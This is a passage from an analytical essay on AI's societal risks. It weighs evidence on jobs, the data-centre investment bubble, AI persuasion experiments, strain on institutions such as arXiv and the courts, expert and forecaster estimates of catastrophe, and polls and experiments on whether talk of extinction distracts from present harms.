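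In the memo's scenario, American job openings fell below 5.5 million in October 2026, with the worst losses in software, finance and consulting. The actual figure was 7.7 million, according to ABC News' *US job openings rose to 7.7 million in October* (2026). The share of jobs that were vacant was the highest since May 2024, and Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that the rise was led by finance and professional services, which are among the fields most exposed to AI. The loop was supposed to have started by now, but in October there was no sign of it in the fields where it should have appeared first. One missed date doesn't refute the scenario, which was explicitly not a prediction.

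November was more ambiguous. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026). One economist called the jobs report "awesomely strong", arguing that employers were running out of people to hire. But some people may have given up looking for work, in which case the low unemployment rate understates the damage. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so workers could buy slightly less, as Citrini had expected. AI could have contributed to that without replacing anybody. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026),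 a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that the rush to build data centres had raised the price of memory chips and other goods enough to push up inflation.

Studies that try to isolate AI's effect on employment mostly find little so far. Carollo and colleagues describe the effect as small and somewhat mixed, with most of the transition probably still to come. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that many firms used AI but few used it deeply, and that the net effect on jobs was small. The executives thought AI had raised productivity by more than was measured. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent improvement in American productivity began too early for generative AI to explain it.

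The studies disagree about young people. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, suggests that AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulties in the job market, and Carollo and colleagues also see some effect on early-career workers. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* finds the evidence inconclusive and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature. The question matters more than the number of jobs involved would suggest, because firms train their future experts by employing beginners. If they stop, little will seem wrong for several years, and then there will be too few experienced people to check the AI's work or do without it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) includes a dashboard that tracks employment by age and exposure to AI, so it is more useful for detecting this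 problem than the unemployment rate.

### Whether the bubble is the nearer danger

Scherer's *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* argues that investors have bet so heavily on a rapid transformation that disappointment would cause an economic crisis, and that politicians are too busy worrying about superintelligence to notice. Eight technology companies make up nearly 40 per cent of the value of America's main share index. Many data centres depend on loans that fall due within a few years, so AI could eventually transform the economy but too late for the borrowers to repay them.

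Scherer weakens this argument by tying it to a claim that language models are of little use because they only predict plausible text. Models have since proved major theorems and found thousands of real software flaws. But a useful technology can still produce a dangerous bubble. Railways were useful, and British investors still lost fortunes on them in the 1840s.

*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) provides stronger evidence of the risk. It estimates that American data centres will require about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6 per cent of GDP a year, a larger share than the railways took. Five big technology companies spent about $97 billion on buildings and equipment in 2020 and are on course to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which for the first time is more than their operations bring in. They increasingly cover the difference with leases,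 private loans and separate companies set up to hold the debt. These arrangements make it harder to see who would lose money if the projects failed.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, is calmer. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026), he uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate what the boom has added so far. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3 per cent of GDP above its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The building boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Rising share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. Because the boom has added little, its reversal in the model falls far short of a recession, taking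 about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second.

Furman warns that this is only one model. It treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, only faster, so it leaves out bankruptcies in which one firm's failure to pay ruins its lenders, which have no equivalent in a boom. The 2008 financial crisis did so much harm largely because banks didn't know who held the bad debts. Furman's estimate is therefore reasonable if the losses fall on rich technology companies and their shareholders, but probably too low if much of the risk comes from the arrangements that Van Nieuwerburgh describes.

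Even a repeat of 2008 would fall far short of societal collapse, but it could still be the modest shock in the accumulative hypothesis. It would also slow repairs elsewhere, since a government short of tax revenue finds it harder to pay for better hospital computers. For now, the bubble is a more immediate danger to the economy than mass replacement of workers, because it requires only that investors have misjudged the timing.

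So far the economy is absorbing AI.

The verdict would change if employment fell among young people in jobs exposed to AI while their older colleagues kept their jobs, or if defaults that started with data-centre lenders reached ordinary banks and pension funds.

### Persuasion

AI can now change people's minds better than skilled humans can, at least when it tries to openly. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Raising donations is a harder test than the one-to-one debates that critics of the ordinary-technology view cited earlier, because donors give up real money. The result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's belief that people were already close to the limit of persuasion, though giving to charity isn't quite the same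 as acting against one's own interests.

Covert persuasion by chatbots seems much weaker than open argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla ran an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

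Secrecy may not fully explain the gap, because an open conversation is entirely about the policy, while the covert chatbot had to wait for a relevant moment. But a company or government secretly slanting a popular assistant would have to do the same, so the experiment is a fair test of that fear. A shift of 1 point could still decide a close vote. If the effect kept growing at the same rate for two years, it would reach 13 points, but people's views might just as well stop shifting after the first few weeks, and only a longer experiment could show which is right.

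Persuasion by AI can also repair damage. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their beliefs with a chatbot that argued against them. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

None of these experiments tests Kasirzadeh's main worry about information, that people will stop being able to agree on facts. Someone can keep the same opinion of a tax while losing trust in photographs. So far, the evidence shows a powerful tool but little lasting harm. Repeated tests of whether people still believe genuine recordings and documents would be more informative, and a steady fall in that belief would be a sign of accumulating damage.

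### Institutions under a flood of AI-made work

AI has made it easy to produce a scientific paper, a legal argument or a school essay, but somebody still has to judge each one. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the website where many scientists first publish their work, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each person to two papers a month, a cap it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education.

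A cap protects the moderators partly by turning away good work along with bad. The bottleneck also extends beyond publishing. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Yet 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and only 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Some of that backlog is a sign of success, since scientists with more good ideas have more to test. It becomes a problem if tired reviewers start letting errors through.

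Courts face a similar difficulty. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. By the end of 2025 the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed several hundred cases involving such inventions. The number is hard to interpret because it includes only inventions that somebody caught. A rise could mean that lawyers are getting more careless or that judges are checking more carefully. A count of invented cases that survived into final judgments would be a much better measure of the damage.

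Some school districts have responded by restricting AI. Education Week reports that New York City banned generative AI for elementary and middle school pupils in September 2026, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test AI's causal effect on students. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set them exercises than when it did the work, but neither use helped consistently. What matters most for resilience is what today's pupils will be able to do without AI as adults, and that will take years to find out.

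AI didn't cause the public's low trust in government. In 1958, about three-quarters of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, but only 17 per cent did in 2025, according to the Pew Research Center. Most of the fall happened before 1980. Low trust still makes AI more dangerous, because people who distrust their government are less likely to follow its instructions in an emergency.

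Overall, these institutions are coping, but often by limiting what they accept, which is a weaker kind of absorption than handling the extra work. If arXiv could lift its cap without a drop in quality, that would be a good sign. If other institutions had to impose caps and the queues kept growing, the damage would be accumulating.

### Why survival proves little

No society has collapsed because of AI, but we should expect that whether or not repair is keeping up with the damage. In the earlier example of falling resilience, the society looked much the same the year before it became weak enough for a shock to destroy it as it did the year after.

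Household finances work the same way. Suppose two families each spend £2,800 a month. One earns £3,000, and the other earns £2,500 and draws the rest from savings of £24,000. After five years both have paid every bill, but the first family has saved £12,000 and the second has only £6,000 left. A £10,000 roof repair would then be an inconvenience for the first family and a crisis for the second. Someone who knew only that the bills had been paid couldn't tell the families apart, because both were certain to pay them.

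The quick recovery from the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 is stronger evidence of resilience than several quiet years, because the failure tested people's ability to recover. But it is evidence only of resilience to that kind of failure at that time.

Recovery time is probably the most useful measurement. Ecologists have found that some lakes and other natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change. Suppose two cities each have four similar power cuts over four years. In one, engineers always restore the supply in about six hours. In the other, it takes them six hours, then eight, then eleven, then fifteen. The second city has not collapsed, but it is losing its ability to repair the grid. Hospitals, banks and software companies could publish how long they take to notice and recover from cyberattacks.

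Backlogs are also informative if we know how people are keeping them down. A software team that clears its list of flaws by hiring engineers has increased its capacity, while one that does so by working every weekend or checking each fix less carefully is using up a reserve, even though its list is just as short.

A third approach is to switch the AI off for a while. A hospital could run one ward for a day without it, or a grid operator could balance supply by hand during a quiet period. If staff did worse each year, that would reveal, before an emergency, a loss of skill that normal performance hides. Pilots already do something similar when they practise in simulators for failures they may never meet.

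Most official measures don't track whether society is absorbing the damage. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Hacker and colleagues object that this threshold could miss a small model that essential services depend on and include a large one that hardly anyone relies on. The threshold may help regulators find capable models, but they can't use it to determine whether a hospital could still treat its patients if one of those models failed.

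## Can anyone estimate the probability of collapse?

Researchers can't currently measure how close a society is to breaking down, so people who want a figure for the risk usually quote experts. In the field's slang, a person's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to AI ending in catastrophe. Published figures range from almost zero to more than 95 per cent. Nearly all of them, including Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent, are for extinction or mass death, but a society can collapse without either.

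### What AI researchers have said

The best-known figure is 5 per cent, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Some of them were asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, and that the mean was higher, at 16.2 per cent, because a minority gave very high figures.

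The researchers asked other respondents, chosen at random, slightly different versions of the question. Adding "within the next 100 years" left the median at 5 per cent, but the median was 10 per cent among those asked only about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. This narrower risk can't be more likely than the broader one, which includes it. The dates people gave were no more consistent. They thought machines had an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but of being able to do every job only by 2116.

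Critics have often suggested that researchers who were worried about AI were more likely to take part. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey by the organisation that ran it, gives good reasons to doubt this. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents received $50, and 15 per cent of those contacted replied. The median was also 5 per cent among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This eases the concern about bias, but it also suggests that careful thought had little effect on the figure.

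Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. AI Impacts concedes that it isn't clear which outcomes respondents had in mind, and that many may not have been thinking of extinction.

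A much smaller number has circulated since April 2026, when Nature published an article asking whether warnings of AI doom were realistic. It cited a survey in which 3 per cent of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry. The headline of Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), which discusses the article, misstates this finding, because researchers who named a different main worry may also worry about existential risk.

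*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by a team at University College London. In June and July 2024 the team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and it analysed 4,260 replies. Asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3,718 people wrote an answer, and the team sorted these into about fifty topics. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 per cent, followed by other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and lost jobs (7.1). Existential risk accounted for 3.4 per cent.

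This measures what people worry about most, not how likely they think it is. A researcher who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance and widespread fraud a 95 per cent chance could honestly name fraud as their main worry. The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted alignment and control (4.0 per cent), advanced AI (2.0) and disempowerment (1.0) as separate topics. Adding them would bring the total to at most about 10 per cent.

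The result shows that extinction is not the chief concern of most AI researchers, though anyone who followed the news in autumn 2026 might have assumed it was. But it is weak evidence about collapse, because Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis includes misinformation, lost jobs and misuse among its harms. A researcher who named one of these could have meant a nuisance or the first stage of a breakdown.

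*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a newer survey about policy wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Their answers don't show how large they think the risk is, because one person may want a slowdown over a 1 per cent risk while another accepts a 20 per cent risk for the sake of the benefits.

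### What forecasters have said

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events a year or so ahead) made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider it the best exercise of its kind, discuss the results in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

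The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Its median estimates for AI appear alongside those from the 2023 survey.

| Event | Who answered | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | AI researchers, 2023 | 5% |
| Extinction by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 3% |
| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% |
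| Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | AI experts, 2022 | 12% |
| Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.1% |

Individual estimates differ even more widely than the medians do. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12 per cent or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25 per cent or less. Few participants changed their minds despite months of argument and cash incentives.

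Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance of happening by that year and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had also overestimated progress in green technology. Over all 38 questions, they were about equally accurate.

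Anyone who thought the risk was low because they expected slow progress in AI should therefore raise their estimate. But the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy and how dangerous they thought the future was, so the results don't show which group to believe about extinction. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, describes a different group, three-quarters of whom gave human-level AI more than a 10 per cent chance of having extremely bad results. Their median forecasts of AI's scores on research tasks in 2025 were mostly close to the actual scores. This is evidence that worried people can understand the technology well, but predicting a test score is very different from predicting what happens to a society.

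The institute also runs a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth round, held in April and May 2026. The experts gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, 24 per cent that it would matter as much as agriculture, and 11 per cent that it would be comparable to the rise of humans. These answers are about the size of AI's effects, not whether they are good or bad, so an AI that ended hunger and one that brought down governments might both rank with agriculture. When asked separately about the next twenty years in the United States, 57.5 per cent of the experts expected a positive effect overall.

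Even this panel has trouble keeping up with AI progress. In the same round, experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a person about 3.4 hours, four times out of five. One model reached 3.1 hours before the round closed.

### No good estimate of collapse

None of these surveys asked about societal collapse, and there is no good estimate of how likely AI is to cause one. The popular percentages can't substitute for such an estimate or even set a reliable upper or lower limit. The tournament defined a catastrophe as mass death within five years, which would exclude the fall of the western Roman Empire but include a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity and left every government in place. The 2023 survey also included permanent disempowerment, which need not involve a collapse.

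The well-known figure that comes closest to a probability of collapse is from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him putting the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. His estimate covers both faulty AI and its misuse by people, companies and states. It surely includes collapse along with several other disasters, and he gave no date for the catastrophe or method for the estimate.

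In the 2023 survey, more than half of the researchers thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. These answers are more relevant to gradual collapse than answers about extinction are, but a level of concern can't be converted into a probability.

A useful question would need to specify a place, a date and a threshold. Researchers could ask, for example, how likely it is that before 2050 some country of more than 50 million people will be unable to supply most of them with food, water and electricity for two years, with AI as a main cause. AI's role would be the hardest part to judge. If the accumulative hypothesis is right, the final shock may have nothing to do with AI, and historians could argue for decades about what had weakened the country beforehand.

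### Whether the numbers mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probability estimates would be worthless even if forecasters were asked a better question. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways, none of which works for the risk of extinction from AI.

One way to estimate the probability is to count past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no species has yet been wiped out by a machine it built. People have suggested animal extinctions or the industrial revolution as comparisons, but we can't tell from either whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Extrapolating from smaller harms doesn't help much either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny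 risk of extinction, but that estimate would cover only present technology.

Another way to estimate a probability is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid hitting the Earth, even though nobody has ever seen it happen, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and how much energy each size releases. No comparable theory predicts what laboratories, governments and future AI systems will do.

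A forecaster's track record is a poor guide to how well they estimate the probability of very rare events. Suppose one person says that a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and another says one in a million. Fifty years without the disaster would be only weak evidence for the second estimate, because there would be a 60 per cent chance of that even if the first were right. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it could take around a hundred million forecasts to reveal the error of a forecaster who was perfect except for never giving a probability below 1 per cent.

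Small changes in wording can also change the answer enormously. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered with a percentage, the median was 5 per cent. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025). AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that a person who meant one in a million would be more likely to write 0 or 1 per cent than 5. Even so, an estimate that can change this much with the form of the question is a weak basis for a law.

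The objection is somewhat less damaging to estimates of collapse. Historians have many collapses to study, and Laplace's rule gives a crude probability of collapse from all causes combined. Those cases offer some evidence about how societies collapse, but not about how much strain AI will put on them. Forecasters could also build a track record by predicting smaller events that do happen, such as week-long power cuts, bank failures and cyberattacks that close hospitals.

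Defenders of forecasting answer that people can't avoid estimating. AI Impacts argues that every decision to hurry a technology or regulate it is a bet on how large the harms and benefits will be. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus similarly argues that Narayanan and Kapoor are making a forecast when they claim that restricting AI would probably increase the danger, and that putting a number on it would let other people check it.

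The post accidentally illustrates its own point. It describes a hypothetical person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, would raise that to one in a thousand if a cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day, and gives such an attack a 1 per cent chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "negligible", "more worried" and "unlikely" instead.

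Numerical estimates are not always clear, though. Lina Khan, then head of America's Federal Trade Commission, bewildered the experts by calling herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) suggests that people in a laboratory can use 10 per cent to mean that they are very uncertain, whereas anyone told by an aircraft maker that a plane had a 10 per cent chance of crashing would refuse to board.

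A doctoral researcher, in a comment that Marcus published, suggests starting with a decision and asking how likely collapse would have to be to change it. Suppose a country could spend £10 billion on manual backups for its power and payment systems, and that this would halve the chance of a collapse costing £10 trillion. The backups would be worth buying if the chance of collapse were above 0.2 per cent. A minister who rejected them as poor value would be implicitly assuming that the chance was lower. If halting AI development also halved the chance but cost £1 trillion, it would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 20 per cent.

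On these invented figures, someone who believed in a 1 per cent risk and someone who believed in 10 per cent would make the same choice both times. They would disagree about a measure costing £200 billion, for which the threshold is 4 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense over a wide range of risks, so in practice they and the forecasters may largely agree on cheap precautions. They differ over expensive ones, where the answer depends on a number that nobody can defend. One reader of their essay pointed out that the same uncertainty also makes it hard to be sure that restrictions would do harm.

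### Multiplying the steps

Some people try to improve on a guess by dividing a disaster into steps. Deliberate misuse, for instance, takes five, from somebody wanting mass harm to damage that people can't repair. The chance of the whole chain is

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub> × *p*<sub>5</sub>,

where each *p* is the chance of that step once all the earlier ones have happened. As in the earlier example, five steps at 50 per cent give about 3 per cent, but five at 80 per cent give about 33 per cent. Somebody who becomes moderately more pessimistic about every step therefore ends up with a risk ten times as high.

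The usual mistake is to estimate each step as if it didn't depend on the others. Suppose a country is equally likely to have strong institutions, which make each of five steps 10 per cent likely, or weak ones, which make each step 90 per cent likely. If nobody knows which it has, each step considered alone has a 50 per cent chance, and multiplying those chances gives about 3 per cent for all five. The correct figure is about 30 per cent, the average of 59 per cent with weak institutions and almost zero with strong ones. If the first step happens, the institutions are probably weak, so the later steps are more likely too.

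Dependence can also lower the risk. A failed attack on one power company might alert all the others.

| Relation between the steps | Chance of all five |
|---|---|
| 50% each, independent | 3% |
| 80% each, independent | 33% |
| 50% each on average, but all 90% or all 10% depending on the institutions | 30% |
| 50% for the first four, then 20% because defenders have been alerted | 1% |

Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 per cent, but warns that a single average misleads when each step is very uncertain. If each of the five chances is separately either 10 or 90 per cent, with both equally likely, there are 32 equally likely combinations and the average risk is again 3 per cent. But the risk is below 1 per cent in 26 of them, about 7 per cent in five, and 59 per cent in one. A government choosing whether to buy insurance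 can use the average, but it would gain far more by finding out which combination applies.

The number of steps is also partly a matter of taste. Someone who splits the same story into ten steps instead of five, and still gives each one 80 per cent, will get 11 per cent instead of 33.

Gradual collapse doesn't fit a chain, because no particular harm has to happen. Suppose a society faces ten separate harms, each with a 30 per cent chance of becoming severe. If it took four particular harms to cause collapse, the risk would be 0.8 per cent. If any four were enough, it would be 35 per cent, and if it took any six, about 5 per cent. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how many severe harms a society can withstand, a threshold Kasirzadeh leaves open.

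## Does talk of catastrophe draw public attention away from present harms?

A probability can change what people worry about even if it has no sound basis. In June 2023, soon after hundreds of scientists and company heads signed the statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial, disputes it, and mentions similar complaints in the *Washington Post*.

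The distraction claim is that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces attention to harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and false information. Because this is a claim about cause and effect, a trend in public concern can't settle it. Suppose the share of people who worry about biased hiring software rises from 30 to 40 per cent during a year of warnings about extinction. The warnings still distracted people if the share would otherwise have reached 50 per cent. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim premise by premise and calls it largely unsupported, partly because attention to immediate concerns held steady or grew while people were also discussing extinction. That trend is good evidence against a large effect, but it can't rule out a small one.

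The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms can mean that the public worries less about them, that lawmakers spend their limited time on other rules, or that donors and governments move money from research on bias to research on extinction. One can happen without the others. For example, a few officials preoccupied with superintelligence could neglect bias even if voters still cared about it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the effects of describing AI as if it were human, accepts that there is evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. So far, researchers have directly tested only the effect on the public.

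### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, each of whom took part only once: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

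Some participants read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so the tone was similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

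The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If fear of extinction pushes out other worries, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Statistically significant after correction |
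|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | No |
| AI's capability to cause them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | No |
| Their likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | No |
| Their likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | No |
| Their impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | Narrowly no |
| Their impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | No |

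The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. A false hypothesis passes the usual significance threshold one time in twenty, so three or four of the 69 could pass by chance.

Only one of the seven changes is a fall, but it is the one the distraction claim predicts, and it narrowly failed the corrected test. Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement in June and found no fall. The June result deserves more weight because every participant rated all the statements, whereas each participant in May rated only one. The published June figures imply that the true effect is probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. A slight distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as the May result is unlikely.

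Participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes only that debate about distant dangers need not make people less alert to current ones.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, overstates the study by treating it as proof that the distraction claim is untrue. The participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas real readers may see hundreds over several years. The participants had also lived through a year of prominent warnings before the first experiment, so even the control group had probably heard that AI might end the world.

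Ratings also don't force people to choose between dangers. Someone can give every danger 10 out of 10, but nobody can read every article or go to every meeting. The experiments included a ranking task and a petition, which come closer to a real choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. The experiments couldn't capture an editor's choices either. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may have no room for one about biased software, so its readers would have no chance to react to it.

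### Longer exposure

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked 815 Americans about AI before and after they read several articles. They mainly wanted to know whether human-like language, such as writing that models "think", changes how people see the technology. Critics often blame such language for exaggerated fears, but it made little or no difference to participants' views.

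Hou and colleagues had an extra group of 97 people read a "doomsday" packet of published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society, to check that their questions could detect a change in views. The group's views changed substantially, which shows that text arguing that AI is dangerous can move opinion in a single session. The packet mixed catastrophe with other harms, so it doesn't test whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The questions would suit such a test, though, because they covered the replacement of workers and responsibility for everyday errors as well as loss of control.

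The other study took place at a Harvard book event in March 2026, where Nate Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes, a moderator put counterarguments to him for another 35, and the audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 89 people estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before and after the event, assuming AI companies would continue largely unhindered. The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

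That change is smaller than it sounds, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Newcomers moved most, with nine of the 15 people who knew a little about the subject raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

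These people had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their median estimate before it was already ten times that of AI researchers. Soares also co-wrote the report on the survey. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. The survey included no questions about jobs or bias, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The results support only the first half of the distraction claim, that warnings make people more afraid of catastrophe.

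### What Americans told pollsters in autumn 2026

Events in the second half of 2026 amounted to a larger, less controlled test of this question. The Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation put AI catastrophe in the news for weeks, and several pollsters asked Americans what they thought.

Public First, a London polling company, questioned 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). CBS News published *Will AI harm humans?* on 18 September, and Quinnipiac University published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026. The wording of the questions varied considerably between polls.

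| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Public First for Politico | The risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| CBS News | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most are worried |
| Quinnipiac University | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very concerned 38%, somewhat concerned 35% |
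| YouGov | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | Concerned: 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives |

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent is the highest total and comes from the mildest question. People can easily be somewhat concerned about something that "could potentially" happen. "Concerned" is also ambiguous, because it may describe how likely people think an event is or how terrible they think it would be. Someone who gives extinction a 1 per cent chance could still be very concerned about it. Public First's question about the size of the risk is clearer, but "eventually" could mean in ten years or in a thousand.

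The answers a poll offers affect its results as much as the question does. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48 per cent chose to pause and 31 per cent to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47 per cent chose, while 30 per cent wanted to stop until the systems' safety could be evaluated. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Depending on the poll, a campaigner could claim that half the country wants a halt or that less than a third does.

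Public First also asked Americans why AI leaders say the technology could kill everyone. About half thought the leaders really believe it, and 26 per cent thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

### A partisan split

Fear of extinction did not rise steadily after ChatGPT came out. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were concerned that AI would end the human race. It found 43 per cent that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36 per cent from a smaller survey at the end of 2024.

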